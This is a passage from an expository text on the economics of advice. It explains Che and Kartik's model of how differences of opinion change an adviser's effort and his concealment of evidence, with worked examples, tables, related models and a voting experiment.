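| 75% | 39% | 61% | 31 points |
| 90% | 54% | 46% | 16 points |
| 100% | 70% | 30% | none |

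The 75% trial tends to favour the truth, so it will raise the manager's belief from 30% to 45% on average if the new technology is better, and lower it to 23% on average if it is worse. The engineer and the manager agree on both figures, but he thinks the technology is probably better and she thinks it is probably worse. So he forecasts a higher average belief for her after the trial than she does.

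Kartik and colleagues prove the two-state version by writing the manager's later belief as a function of the engineer's. She starts with a lower belief than he does, so the function curves upward. A better trial spreads his later beliefs more widely around 70%, which raises the average of an upward-curving function, so he expects her later belief to be higher. In the 75% trial, a good result raises his belief by 17.5 points and hers by 26, while a bad one lowers his by 26 and hers by 17.5.

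It follows that two people never expect evidence to widen the gap between them, though a particular result may. For the two people at 10% and 1%, a favourable result from the 75% trial widens the gap from 9 points to 22. But a favourable result is not very likely, and an unfavourable one shrinks the gap to about 3. The person at 10% therefore expects an average gap of 8.9 points after the trial, and the person at 1% expects 8.0.

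Che and Kartik's formula requires more than this. Their adviser loses the square of every miss, so an occasional wide gap hurts him more than the average gap suggests. Suppose the person at 10% is advising the person at 1%, the unknown fact is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the payoff is the same as in the main model. The squared gap between them is 0.0081 before the trial, and he expects it to be about 0.0153 afterwards. The persuasion term is therefore negative, even though he expects the trial to move her towards him. He still wants the trial because the reduction in uncertainty outweighs this, but it is worth only a quarter of what it would be if she shared his 10%. This cannot happen in the normal case, where the gap shrinks by the same proportion whatever the signal.

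With more than two possible states, the theorem needs two conditions. For any two possible values, the more optimistic person must put relatively more weight on the higher one, and a higher signal must always favour higher values. Che and Kartik's model meets both conditions. With only two states, every pair of priors and every experiment meets them once the signals are put in the right order.

An example from Alonso and Câmara breaks the condition on signals. A politician wants a bureaucrat to be enthusiastic about a project that may be worth 1, 1.5 or 2. She gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, and he gives them 10%, 40% and 50%, so her average is 1.1 and his is 1.7. She runs a pilot that shows only whether the project is worth exactly 1.5. She is 90% sure that it will rule out 1.5, which would raise his estimate to 1.83 because he thinks 2 is much likelier than 1. She therefore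 expects his average to end up at 1.80, further from her own than when he started. The result "not 1.5" favours both the highest and the lowest value, so it cannot be ranked.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) give a starker case in *Online Appendix to Information Validates the Prior*. Anne is certain that the lowest of three values is the true one, and Bob has ruled it out. If a test shows only whether the middle value is correct, Anne is sure it will rule that value out and leave Bob believing the highest is true.

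In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser controls only how hard he looks for evidence. An adviser who can also design the test may choose one like the politician's, in which case he is not necessarily trying to bring anyone closer to his own opinion.

### Evidence on the persuasion motive

As field evidence, Che and Kartik report a simple regression showing that majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more justices dissent. They take dissent on the court as a sign that its audience is also divided, so the majority has more people to persuade. This pattern fits the idea that disagreement increases effort, but length is a loose measure of effort. Hard cases probably produce both more dissent and longer opinions, and a majority that faces a written dissent has more points to answer.

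Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026) provide a more direct test in *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*. They compare how much people want a group to have information with how much they would want it if they were deciding alone. They prove that the difference rises with the disagreement a person expects if the group stays uninformed, and falls with the disagreement expected once the group is informed. The expression μ² − B² has the same form, with the gap before the evidence counting in favour of searching and the gap after it counting against.

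In one of their examples, Jane must choose between the status quo, which pays 0, and a change that pays her −1 or 6 with equal chances. Alone, she would choose the change, and she would pay 0.5 to learn the outcome in advance. If she instead has to decide by majority vote with Anne, who gets −4 or 2 from the change, and Bob, who gets 2 or −4, information is worth more to her. Without it, Anne and Bob both vote for the status quo and outvote Jane. With it, one of them always votes as Jane does. She would pay 3 for the group to learn the outcome in advance, six times what she would pay when deciding alone. If Anne and Bob had payoffs that led the group to choose the change whatever it learned, she would pay nothing.

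In the experiment, 159 students at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia each joined a group with two programmed voters. The group chose by majority between an option that always paid 10 tokens and one whose payment depended on a signal that was equally likely to be high or low. In the first of four rounds, the programmed voters had the same payoffs as the student. Figueroa and colleagues asked each student whether they would buy the signal at each of 11 prices, to measure how much they valued it when nobody disagreed.

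In the later rounds, each programmed voter had a 50% chance of having different payoffs. The experimenters chose these so that the voters might disagree with the student before the signal, after a low signal, after a high signal, or in some combination. The student then decided whether the group would see the signal, at the price they had been willing to pay in the first round. This was formally a vote, but the student's choice always decided the outcome. Before choosing, students knew exactly how each kind of programmed voter would behave.

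For 80 students the signal was individually valuable, meaning that their best choice depended on whether it was low or high. Disagreement before the signal made these students 42 percentage points more likely to buy it for the group. Disagreement after a low signal made them 16 points less likely to buy it, and disagreement after a high signal made them 20 points less likely. Figueroa and colleagues predicted the direction of all three effects. The effect of disagreement before the signal was about 50 points among students who had sat on a student council or similar body and 36 among those who had not, but each figure comes from only about 40 students, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

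These estimates depend on how well the analysis accounts for changes over the session. The payoffs came in a set order, and students for whom the signal was valuable faced disagreement before the signal only in the third and fourth rounds. Figueroa and colleagues adjust for a steady trend over the session. If students' interest in buying information instead dropped sharply after the first round and then levelled off, some of the 42 points would reflect that pattern rather than disagreement.

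For the other 79 students, the signal could not change which option they preferred. Figueroa and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of any of the three kinds of disagreement from zero in this group, and the estimate for disagreement before the signal was slightly negative, at about −6 points. This weakens the case for the persuasion motive, because these students could gain from the signal only through its effect on the other votes. However, many of them do not seem to have understood the task. Only 19 of the 79 answered the price questions consistently and put a value close to zero on a signal that was useless to them. Among those 19, the estimates had the predicted signs, but only the one for disagreement after a high signal came close to statistical significance.

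The experiment also produced disagreement by giving the voters different payoffs. The students all knew that the two signals were equally likely, so none had reason to think the evidence would prove them right and the others wrong. They could only work out from the payoffs that the signal would, in some rounds, bring the others into line. The experiment therefore tests whether people will pay to turn expected disagreement into expected agreement, but not whether they search because they believe they are right and expect the facts to show it, as Che and Kartik's adviser does. The signal was also public, so the motive to avoid prejudice played no part, and students bought it at a known price instead of working for an uncertain result.

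## When a disagreeing adviser leaves the decision-maker better informed

In their fourth proposition, Che and Kartik partly settle whether a disagreeing adviser's extra effort outweighs what he hides. If the decision-maker can choose from a pool that includes people whose opinions differ slightly from hers, at least one adviser who disagrees will serve her better than one who agrees, no matter how noisy the evidence is.

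### Why a small disagreement always helps

Write p(μ) for the chance that an adviser with opinion μ finds a signal. Let W(μ) be the decision-maker's expected payoff when his search succeeds, and V(μ) her expected payoff when it fails. Choosing him gives her

U(μ) = p(μ)W(μ) + (1 − p(μ))V(μ)

The gain from extra effort and the harm from concealment are both zero at μ = 0, so whether disagreement leaves the decision-maker better informed depends on how fast each grows as μ moves away from zero.

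The persuasion motive makes a signal worth ρ(2 − ρ)μ² more to the adviser who disagrees than to a like-minded one. When μ is small, his extra effort is roughly proportional to this difference, so doubling μ roughly quadruples the extra effort.

The decision-maker's expected loss from concealment grows with the cube of μ. The adviser hides a band of signals 2B/ρ long, and B is proportional to μ, so the chance that a signal falls in the band is roughly proportional to μ. When he hides a signal, she acts on his silence, and her action is wrong by at most 2B. Her loss is the square of that error, so it is proportional to μ². Multiplying the chance by the loss gives μ³. When he has found nothing, her suspicion of his silence causes an even smaller loss. It shifts her action by an amount proportional to μ², so the loss is proportional to μ⁴.

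When the disagreement is small enough, the gain from effort, which grows with the square of the disagreement, exceeds the loss, which grows with its cube. The slope of U at μ = 0 is zero, and its curvature there is p″(0) × (W(0) − V(0)). The first factor is positive because effort rises on both sides of zero, and the second is positive because a signal is worth having. The decision-maker's payoff is therefore at a local minimum when her adviser agrees with her exactly, and a small disagreement in either direction raises it.

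The result is easiest to see when evidence is perfect, so that ρ is 1 and B is zero. The adviser then has no reason to hide anything, and every difference of opinion increases her effort without reducing what she reveals. The same must be true of any particular adviser if the evidence is almost perfect, because a slight loss of precision can only slightly change her payoff. The proof for noisy evidence needs the comparison of squares and cubes.

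The fourth proposition does not depend on which equilibrium one picks for an adviser, because there is only one when the adviser's opinion is close enough to the decision-maker's.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are newly calculated from Che and Kartik's formulas, not taken from their paper. The prior variance and the variance of the signal's noise are both 1, and the cost of effort is still c(p) = p²/(1 − p). Then ρ is one half, and a signal cuts the variance of anyone's belief from 1 to 0.5.

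A like-minded adviser values a signal at 0.5, the amount by which it reduces uncertainty. He chooses a success probability of p = 1 − 1/√1.5, or about 0.18. The decision-maker's expected loss is 0.5 if the adviser obtains the signal and 1 if he doesn't, for an average of 0.908.

If the adviser's opinion is 1 instead and his effort is held fixed, his interim bias is 0.5, so he hides signals in an interval of length 2, from about −2.08 to −0.08. The decision-maker allows for this by choosing about −0.04 when he is silent. Her expected loss rises to 0.928, as the second proposition implies.

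If the disagreeing adviser can choose his own effort, a signal is worth about 1.47 to him. Of this, 0.5 comes from reducing uncertainty, 0.75 from persuasion, 0.19 from avoiding prejudice, and 0.03 from the option of hiding the signal. His chance of finding a signal rises to 0.36, twice that of the like-minded adviser. Because the decision-maker expects him to have found something more often, she lowers the action she takes when he is silent to −0.09, and he now hides signals between −2.18 and −0.18. Her expected loss falls to 0.857.

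The decision-maker thinks the disagreeing adviser would hide 39% of the signals he finds. But he finds so many more than a like-minded adviser that she still sees a signal 22% of the time, compared with 18% with the like-minded one. The hidden signals also matter less to her, because most of them lie fairly close to her starting point and would not have moved her action far from what she does when he is silent.

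If all evidence were public, the same adviser would succeed with probability 0.33 and the decision-maker's expected loss would be 0.833. Being able to hide evidence makes him work slightly harder but leaves her slightly worse off, because she loses more from what he hides than she gains from his extra effort.

The table extends the calculation to other opinions. The two middle columns split the change in her loss, compared with having a like-minded adviser, into what she gains from the adviser's extra effort and what she loses because the adviser hides signals and she is suspicious of silence. Each figure is rounded separately.

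| Difference of opinion, μ | Chance that he finds a signal | Gain from extra effort | Cost of concealment | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.887 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.196 | 0.103 | 0.816 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.286 | 0.109 | 0.731 |

At μ = 0.5, the gain is about five times the cost. At μ = 2, it is less than twice the cost, but the decision-maker is still better off than with any adviser higher up the table. At μ = 0.1, which the table leaves out, the gain is about 0.001 and the cost about 0.00003, consistent with the comparison of squares and cubes.

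### How much disagreement is best

The fourth proposition does not establish how far the best adviser's opinion is from the decision-maker's. Its proof concerns only values of μ near 0, and it would hold whether the best adviser disagreed slightly or strongly.

In the worked example, no amount of disagreement is best. The decision-maker's loss is still falling at μ = 4, and as μ grows without limit it approaches 0.5, her loss when she always has a signal. An adviser with an extreme opinion is almost certain to find evidence. She knows this, so she takes his silence as a strong sign that he is hiding unfavourable evidence. He therefore shows nearly everything, and unravelling returns. This result is hard to take literally, because at μ = 4 each person thinks the other's best guess is four standard deviations from the truth, yet neither doubts the other's judgement or the quality of the evidence.

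In a 2007 version of the paper, Che and Kartik used a different cost function and plotted the decision-maker's payoff against the adviser's opinion for three values of ρ. A like-minded adviser was not her best choice in any of the three cases. They also found that she may want an adviser whose opinion is further from hers when the signal deserves more weight relative to her prior, since finding it then matters more.

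That version also points out that assuming an unlimited range of actions makes extreme advisers look more useful. If the manager could spend only within a fixed range, an engineer who was sure that the right amount was far above the maximum would want the maximum whatever a trial found. Information would be unlikely to change his mind, so he would have less direct reason to look for it. Che and Kartik expect the best adviser to be less extreme in that case, but still not like-minded.

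Evans and Reiche (2023), in *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, suggest that the best choice of adviser also depends on the shape of the decision-maker's prior. They compare a contrarian, whose preferences run against what she would choose on her prior, with a conformist. When the adviser can learn only coarse information, the contrarian acquires more on average and is the better choice. When he is fully informed, or can learn fine detail easily, the conformist is better if the prior is symmetric with a single peak, and the contrarian is better if it has two peaks. Their advisers differ from the decision-maker in goals, not beliefs, so the paper does not test Che and Kartik's proposition. Its results do fit the idea that a dissenter is useful because he gathers more information, and that he loses much of this advantage when information is easy to get.

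### Whose opinion measures the gain

Che and Kartik measure the decision-maker's gain using her own prior. This makes sense when asking which adviser she would choose, but she, rather than the adviser, may be wrong.

The expected loss depends heavily on whose prior is used to calculate it. With a like-minded adviser, the decision-maker's expected loss is 0.908 by her own prior but 1.77 by the prior of the adviser whose opinion is 1, because he thinks she starts from the wrong place. By his prior, her loss falls to 1.66 if he advises her instead. An observer who thought the truth lay on the other side of her, at −1, would also put her loss at 1.77 with the like-minded adviser, and at 1.59 with the one who disagrees. This observer expects the disagreeing adviser to hide many signals but still prefers him because he works so much harder. In this example, people with all three opinions would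 advise her to pick the adviser who disagrees, although the proposition guarantees that he is the better choice only by her own prior.

The same reasoning applies where nobody chooses the adviser. Che and Kartik suggest that unorthodox scientists make a disproportionately large share of discoveries, and that they can serve the public even though they do not always reveal what they know. If a tenth of the scientists in the example had an opinion of 1 and the rest agreed with the public, the dissenters would find 18% of the signals. The public would expect to see fewer signals from them, because it thinks they hide some, but their share of the published signals would still be about 12%.

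### Disagreement about how good the evidence is

Two people can also share the same best guess but disagree about how much to trust a signal. In Che and Kartik's 2007 version, advisers differ from the decision-maker only in this way. An adviser who trusts his evidence more than the decision-maker does always thinks she responds too weakly to it. He never wants to hide a signal, because showing it moves her in what he considers the right direction. So if he reports nothing, she can conclude that he found nothing.

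An overconfident adviser also works harder, because he thinks a signal is worth more. In the worked example, an adviser who believed that his signals were perfect would succeed with probability 0.24 and leave the decision-maker with an expected loss of 0.878. She would do better than with a like-minded adviser, and he would conceal nothing. Che and Kartik proved that, among advisers who differ only in confidence, she does best with the most overconfident one available. This result depends on the adviser showing her the signal itself, so that she can weigh it herself. An overconfident adviser who could report only his conclusions would be more dangerous.

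### Decision-makers who discount surprising evidence

So far the decision-maker has treated every signal alike, however much it surprised her, but many people do not. Che and Kartik consider someone with confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as supporting what one already believes. Following a 1999 paper by Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag, they suppose that she sometimes ignores a signal, and is more likely to do so the further it is from her prior. The adviser knows that she does this, but she does not.

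An adviser with a distant opinion expects to find the kind of signal the decision-maker ignores, so he has less reason to look. Suppose that all evidence is public and that she heeds a signal s with probability e^(−s²/4). She would then heed a signal of 1 about 78% of the time, a signal of 2 about 37% and a signal of 3 about 11%. With the other figures as before, a like-minded adviser would succeed with probability 0.08, and one with μ = 2 with probability 0.22. Effort would peak at 0.24 when μ is about 2.7 and fall to 0.18 at μ = 4, compared with 0.73 there if she heeded every signal. The best amount of disagreement is now well short of the extreme. Che and Kartik found that some disagreement still helps as long as the bias is not too strong.

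A rational decision-maker may behave in much the same way if she is unsure whether the adviser is competent, because she then uses a surprising signal to judge him as well as the facts. Suppose the example is unchanged except that she thinks there is a 20% chance that his signals are worthless noise, with mean 0 and variance 10. After a signal of 2, she is 80% sure that he is competent and moves her action to 0.80. A signal of 4 would be very unusual from a competent adviser, so her confidence in him falls to 27% and she moves only to 0.53, less than she did after the weaker signal. An adviser who expects signals of about 4 can foresee this, which weakens his motive to search.

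Che and Kartik conclude that where advisers' expertise is less well established, leaders should appoint people whose opinions are closer to their own. Leaders who are surer of their own opinions will also be quicker to blame a surprising finding on the adviser's incompetence. Che and Kartik suggest that these differences may explain why some leaders welcome dissent more than others, and cite press reports in 2008 that Barack Obama's cabinet would argue more than George W. Bush's had. But a leader who rejects a dissenter's evidence may be biased or may have good reason to doubt the dissenter, and outsiders cannot tell which.

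The gain also depends on what the adviser can prove. If he can prove only that he found something, not what it was, Che and Kartik expect their main points to still hold, at least in the most informative equilibrium. If he cannot prove even that, he can make the same claims whether or not he has worked, and they doubt that disagreement would still make him work harder.

### Paying the adviser to take part

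The comparison so far has left out the adviser's effort. In the worked example, choosing the adviser whose opinion is 1 over a like-minded one reduces the decision-maker's expected loss by 0.051, but it raises the burden of the adviser's effort from 0.041 to 0.208, an increase more than three times as large. If her loss and his effort counted equally, the like-minded adviser would be the better choice. Che and Kartik made the general point in 2007 that a planner who gives the two equal weight would choose an adviser who shares the planner's opinion, because he shows everything and already weighs effort against accuracy as the planner would. A disagreeing adviser is the better choice only if good decisions matter more than the adviser's effort, for instance because they affect many people.

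A decision-maker who must pay her adviser enough for him to accept the job has to take some account of his effort. Che and Kartik's eighth proposition covers this case when evidence is either public or perfect. She pays a fixed wage, and the adviser compares taking the job with refusing it and having someone else advise her. Che and Kartik assume that the replacement's opinion would be no further from hers than the original adviser's.

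They prove that the decision-maker should still choose an adviser who disagrees with her if she cares more about good decisions, relative to money, than the advisers do, or if an adviser close to her opinion expects to be replaced by someone even closer.

The second condition can make the dissenter cheaper to hire. In the worked example with public evidence, suppose a like-minded adviser replaces anyone who refuses the job. A like-minded candidate then loses nothing by refusing, because his replacement will do exactly what he would have done. The decision-maker must therefore pay him 0.041, the whole cost of his effort. The candidate whose opinion is 1 expects to lose 1.75 if he takes the job (1.58 from her decisions and 0.17 from effort) and 1.77 if he refuses, so he would take it without pay.

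If the adviser expected to be replaced by somebody who shared his opinion, the decision-maker would have to pay him the full 0.167. Her expected loss would be 0.075 lower than with a like-minded adviser, but her wage bill would be 0.125 higher, so she would choose him only if she valued good decisions about 1.7 times as much as he did. With a smaller difference of opinion, she would choose him at any ratio above 1. The need to pay the adviser therefore limits how much disagreement is worth having, but does not always rule it out.

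### Advisers who keep looking until they find what they want

The adviser in Che and Kartik's model searches once, so a stronger motive only makes him more likely to find something. Felgenhauer and Schulte, in *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014), studied an adviser who can keep running experiments in private and show only the results that suit him. A stronger motive makes each result this adviser shows less convincing.

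In the model, a claim is either true or false, and everyone initially gives it a 50% chance of being true. The decision-maker will act only if she is sufficiently convinced that the claim is true, but the adviser wants her to act whether or not it is. Each experiment costs him the same amount and gives the right answer with a fixed probability. He learns from his failures and stops when the chance of success no longer justifies the cost. She cannot see how many experiments he has run.

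Suppose that the decision-maker starts out 50% sure of a claim, that each experiment is right seven times in eight, and that one favourable result is enough to persuade her. If persuading her is worth 4 times the cost of an experiment, the adviser tries once and gives up if he fails, so a favourable result should make her 87.5% sure. If it is worth 6 times the cost, he tries again after one failure. A favourable result should then make her only 81% sure, because it might have come from his second attempt. If it is worth 8 times the cost or more, he keeps going until he succeeds. He will eventually succeed whether or not the claim is true, so she should stay at 50%.

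Felgenhauer and Schulte conclude that the same evidence can be more persuasive from a small environmental group than from a large company, because the company would have kept looking for favourable results for longer. If experiments are free, no amount of favourable evidence can persuade the decision-maker, even though the adviser could find out the truth almost for certain.

A decision-maker can often restore the value of an adviser's evidence by asking for more of it. Suppose that persuading her is worth 10 times the cost of an experiment to him, so that a single favourable result is worthless as evidence. If she insists on two favourable results, he will give up if the first two experiments fail. Two favourable results should then leave her 81% sure, which is useful, though well below the 98% they would justify if he had run only two experiments. If she set too high a standard, he would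 not start at all.

This remedy fails if there is a limit on how much evidence the adviser can show the decision-maker, such as a journal's limit on the length of papers. If an editor will consider at most five results, each right seven times in eight, the author cannot persuade her once publication is worth 40 times the cost of an experiment. Felgenhauer and Schulte argue that strict rules about acceptable methods can help, since they make favourable results harder to find. They also note that appendices took up about 6% of the average paper in the journal *Econometrica* in 1985 and about 21% in 2009, while papers nearly doubled in length. This would fit with cheaper computing leading editors to ask for more checks, though other things changed in those years too.

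A different opinion can have the same effect on an adviser as a stake in the decision. Suppose that persuading the decision-maker is worth 4 times the cost of an experiment, and that the adviser starts out 90% sure of the claim while she is at 50%. If his first experiment fails, he puts it down to bad luck and tries again, which he would not do if he had also started at 50%. If she knows this, a favourable result should leave her 81% sure, rather than the 87.5% that a single experiment would justify. When the adviser can keep sampling, his confidence makes him work harder, but it also makes a favourable result weaker evidence. Recording experiments before they are run would remove the problem, because she could then see the failures.

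An adviser can also influence the decision-maker by choosing what to investigate. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, considers an adviser who can secretly learn as much or as little as he likes at no cost. If he can prove good news to her, he reveals everything he learns, but he influences her by choosing not to learn the rest.

Suppose that a project has a 30% chance of being good, and the decision-maker will approve it if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. An adviser who wants it approved would choose a test that either shows that the project is bad or raises the chance that it is good to exactly 50%. The second result comes up 60% of the time. She approves the project in those cases and is wrong in half of them, so she makes the right decision 70% of the time. Although the adviser hides nothing from her, she would do equally well by rejecting the project without any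 advice.

In Escudé's model, the decision-maker does best when the adviser can prove only that the project is certainly good, and cannot prove anything less conclusive. The adviser must then learn the whole truth to have any chance of getting the project approved, and he reveals what he learns.

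## Disagreement about facts compared with disagreement about goals

Some advisers agree with the decision-maker about the facts but want something different from her. An engineer might want more money for the new technology because his own team would grow. Che and Kartik allow for this by changing the adviser's payoff from −(a − ω)² to

−(a − ω − b)²

If both people knew ω, she would choose ω and he would want ω + b, where b is his preference bias. In the firm, an engineer with b = 1 always wants to spend one million more than the manager would if she knew the facts, and no evidence will change that.

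### The same concealment but less effort

Once both have seen a signal s, the adviser wants the action ρs + (1 − ρ)μ + b, so his interim bias is now

B = (1 − ρ)μ + b

In the firm, ρ is 0.8. An engineer who thinks the right figure is 5 but has no bias in his goals has an interim bias of 1, as does an engineer who shares the manager's prior but wants one million more. Which signals an adviser hides depends only on his interim bias, B, and on how the manager responds to silence. If she expects the same effort from both engineers, they will hide the same signals and she will be equally suspicious of both when they report nothing.

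The two engineers do not have the same reason to search. Suppose everybody sees the result and the second engineer's bias rises to 5, so that both men want 5 when the manager would choose zero. As before, a signal is worth 27.2 to the engineer who disagrees about the facts. The engineer with different goals shares the manager's prior, so he expects both the signals and her spending to average zero. Whatever the signal, he will want to spend 5 more than she does, so he loses 25 from the disagreement with or without evidence. He therefore has no persuasion motive, and a signal is worth only 3.2 to him, the same as to a like-minded adviser.

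In general, a signal that everybody sees is worth

Δ = (σ₀² − σ̃²) + ρ(2 − ρ)μ² + 2ρbμ

The bias b appears only in the last term, where it multiplies μ, so it has no effect on an adviser who shares the decision-maker's prior.

When only the adviser sees the result, a preference bias does make him work somewhat harder, because he wants to avoid the suspicion his silence would raise and because he can hide results he dislikes. The table uses Che and Kartik's formulas to compare the two kinds of adviser in the earlier worked example, where a like-minded adviser finds a signal 18% of the time and leaves the decision maker with an expected loss of 0.908.

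| Interim bias, B | Different opinion only: chance he finds a signal | Her expected loss | Different goals only: chance he finds a signal | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.857 | 0.21 | 0.916 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.816 | 0.29 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.731 | 0.40 | 0.884 |

A biased adviser serves her better than a like-minded one only when b is above about 1.3, and he serves her worse at b = 0.5 or b = 1. Che and Kartik plot an example with the same shape and a threshold of about 1.4. If no available adviser is that biased, she should prefer one who shares her goals.

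For a small difference of opinion, the benefit of the adviser's extra effort grows faster with the difference than the harm from concealment does. For a small difference in goals, both grow with the cube of the difference, so either can be larger. In the example, the harm is larger, so a small bias leaves the decision maker worse off.

A large bias can help because it increases the adviser's loss when the decision maker is suspicious of his silence. If she responds to silence by cutting her action by x, his squared loss rises by 2bx + x², which increases with b. At b = 2 he hides nearly every signal that would lower her action, but he searches more than twice as hard as a like-minded adviser.

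### Zealots and sceptics

Che and Kartik call the term 2ρbμ reinforcement. It is positive when an adviser's goals and opinion point in the same direction, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose two engineers each want 2 million more than the best amount for the firm. One thinks the best amount is 1 million above the manager's estimate, and the other thinks it is 1 million below. Che and Kartik would call the first a zealot, because he expects the evidence to support what he wants anyway, and the second a sceptic. A company scientist whose bonus depends on a drug's approval, but who doubts that the drug works, is also a sceptic.

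Without evidence, the zealot wants to spend 3 and the manager spends nothing. The zealot expects a signal to cut that gap to 2.2. The sceptic wants to spend 1, and he expects a signal to widen the gap from 1 to 1.8, because it will probably lead the manager to spend less. If everybody sees the result, a signal is worth 7.36 to the zealot and 0.96 to the sceptic. With the cost of effort used before, the zealot finds a signal 65% of the time, a like-minded engineer 51% and the sceptic 29%, so the sceptic works less hard than the like-minded engineer. If the sceptic's bias were 3 instead of 2, a signal would have negative value to him and he would not search at all.

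Che and Kartik prove that a zealot, who believes the facts favor the side he has a stake in, also works harder than a doubter with the same stake when the adviser sees the result in private. A decision-maker who must take advice from somebody with a stake may therefore find a zealot more useful, though a doubter may look more balanced.

### An adviser with a reason to search and nothing to hide

The bias from an adviser's goals can also offset the bias from his opinion. If b = −(1 − ρ)μ, his interim bias is zero. He still disagrees with the decision-maker before the evidence comes in, so he has a reason to search. Once he has a signal, he wants the same action as she does, so he reveals everything.

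In the firm, this would be an engineer who thinks the right figure is 5 but wants the firm to spend 1 million less than the best amount, perhaps because his own team maintains the old technology. A signal is worth 19.2 to him, compared with 27.2 if his goals matched the manager's and 3.2 if he were like-minded. He finds one 78% of the time and never hides it. Che and Kartik point out that if the decision-maker could choose any combination of opinion and goals, she could keep increasing the adviser's effort by raising μ and lowering b, without losing any evidence.

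The decision maker would not always want an adviser with offsetting goals, because the opposing goals that stop him hiding evidence also weaken his motive to find it. In the worked example, if the most distant opinion available is 1, an adviser with offsetting goals leaves her with an expected loss of 0.878, compared with 0.857 for an adviser who has the same opinion and no preference bias but sometimes hides what he finds. If she can find an adviser whose opinion is 4, offsetting goals lower her loss from 0.731 to 0.713. Che and Kartik note more generally that some interim bias can be best when the pool of advisers is limited.

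Such a person would also be hard to identify, because the decision-maker would have to know his opinion and his goals separately, and either can lead to the same conduct. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) studies experts who must gather costly information before they decide for somebody else. It shows that an outsider who sees only how often an expert picks each option cannot work out both the expert's beliefs and his preferences. Asking him may not help, because an adviser with a stake in the decision has an incentive to present his preference as an honest opinion.

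A bias that exactly offsets an adviser's difference of opinion does so only for evidence of one quality. The engineer's bias of −1 cancels the effect of his opinion when ρ is 0.8. If the next trial is noisier and ρ falls to 0.5, his interim bias becomes 1.5 and he starts hiding results again.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Che and Kartik's conclusion that different goals alone give an adviser no motive to persuade depends on the decision-maker being able to choose any number. When evidence can move her choice up or down by any amount, an adviser who shares her prior expects the upward and downward movements to balance. If she can only accept or reject a project, and would reject it without evidence, new evidence can only help someone who wants it accepted. This is probably why the students in Figueroa and colleagues' experiment wanted to buy information even though they differed from the other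 voters in payoffs but not in beliefs.

In *Costly Expertise*, Gerardi and Yariv (2007) study a principal who must continue or abort a project that is equally likely to be great or inferior. She worries more about continuing an inferior project than about aborting a great one, so without advice she aborts. Experts can buy evidence that everybody sees, but nobody else can see how much they spent on its accuracy. Each expert loses q if an inferior project continues and 1 − q if a great one is aborted, where q is between 0 and 1 and differs from expert to expert.

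If she hires one expert and follows his evidence, his goals make no difference. Evidence with accuracy p is wrong equally often about great and inferior projects, so his expected loss is

½(1 − q)(1 − p) + ½q(1 − p) = ½(1 − p)

and q disappears. If great projects were more common than inferior ones, she would want an expert who cares only about stopping great projects by mistake (q = 0). If they were rarer, she would want one who cares only about the opposite mistake.

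The principal can do better with two experts if the marginal cost of accuracy rises steeply enough. She consults one, aborts if his evidence is bad, and otherwise follows the second expert's evidence. In the best pair, both experts have q = 0, so they lean against her and are more extreme than she is. Suppose the second expert's evidence is right 80% of the time. A mistake by the first expert then changes the decision 80% of the time if the project is great, but only 20% of the time if it is inferior, because the second expert usually catches the error. Extra accuracy is therefore worth 0.4 to the first expert if he has q = 0 and 0.22 if he has q = 0.6. If the principal is worried enough about inferior projects, no evidence the experts would gather could change her mind, and she should hire nobody.

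In *Producing and Manipulating Information* (2003), the working paper behind their 2005 article, Dur and Swank also study a yes-or-no choice, but they favour a moderate adviser. The adviser recommends accepting or rejecting a project, and the policy-maker cannot check his reasons. He always has information to report, and his effort makes that information more likely to be right.

A simple example illustrates why a moderate adviser works hardest. Suppose a project's value to each person is an unknown amount, equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, plus a fixed amount that reflects that person's values. The minister's fixed amount is −2, so without advice she says no. If she follows her adviser's recommendation, learning the unknown amount is worth 2.5 to an adviser whose fixed amount is 0, 1.6 to one who shares her −2, and 0.9 to one at +4. The adviser at +4 gains little because he would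 recommend the project anyway unless he learned that the unknown amount was below −4.

The yes-or-no choice, to which Che and Kartik attribute the difference from their own result, cannot fully explain it. In the same paper, Dur and Swank keep the yes-or-no choice but suppose instead that the adviser finds either conclusive evidence or nothing, and that the policy-maker sees whatever he finds. She then accepts the project only if evidence shows that the unknown amount is above 2, which happens 40% of the time. The evidence is worth 1.6 to the adviser who shares her values and 4.0 to the one at +4, and the best adviser is now one who leans strongly against her.

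The two versions differ in what the adviser needs to get his way. An adviser with a strong leaning can recommend what he wants if the policy-maker trusts his word, but he has to find evidence if only evidence will change her mind. When Dur and Swank let the policy-maker check the evidence but still assume that the adviser always has some, of unknown quality, and can hide it, the moderate adviser is best again. The opposed adviser's advantage therefore depends on the chance that the search finds nothing, in which case the policy-maker acts on her own view.

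### Advisers who do not care about the facts

Che and Kartik's adviser wants a decision that depends on the facts, even when his goals are biased. Many advisers, such as salesmen, want the same decision whatever the facts are. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) models a sender who shares the decision-maker's 50% prior on a claim and wants her to believe it as strongly as possible. Suppose he can look for evidence that is right 80% of the time. If he must show whatever he finds, her belief is equally likely to move to 80% or 20%. The average is still 50%, so he does not search.

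The adviser searches only if he can hide bad results. Xu and Suen suppose that hiding carries a penalty, such as the risk of exposure. In one example, a search that succeeds with probability x costs 0.135x², measured in the same units as the decision maker's belief. With a penalty of 0.05, he finds evidence 93% of the time and hides 80% of the bad results. If the penalty doubles to 0.10, he finds evidence only 62% of the time and hides every bad result. Her expected loss rises from 0.17 to 0.21, compared with 0.25 if she had no evidence.

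The higher penalty makes the sender search less. She then finds it easier to believe that a silent sender has found nothing, so he loses less by staying silent and hides more. Xu and Suen prove that this happens whenever the cost of searching is quadratic. They conclude that effort and openness can move in the same direction, whereas in Che and Kartik's model they move in opposite directions when the difference of opinion grows.

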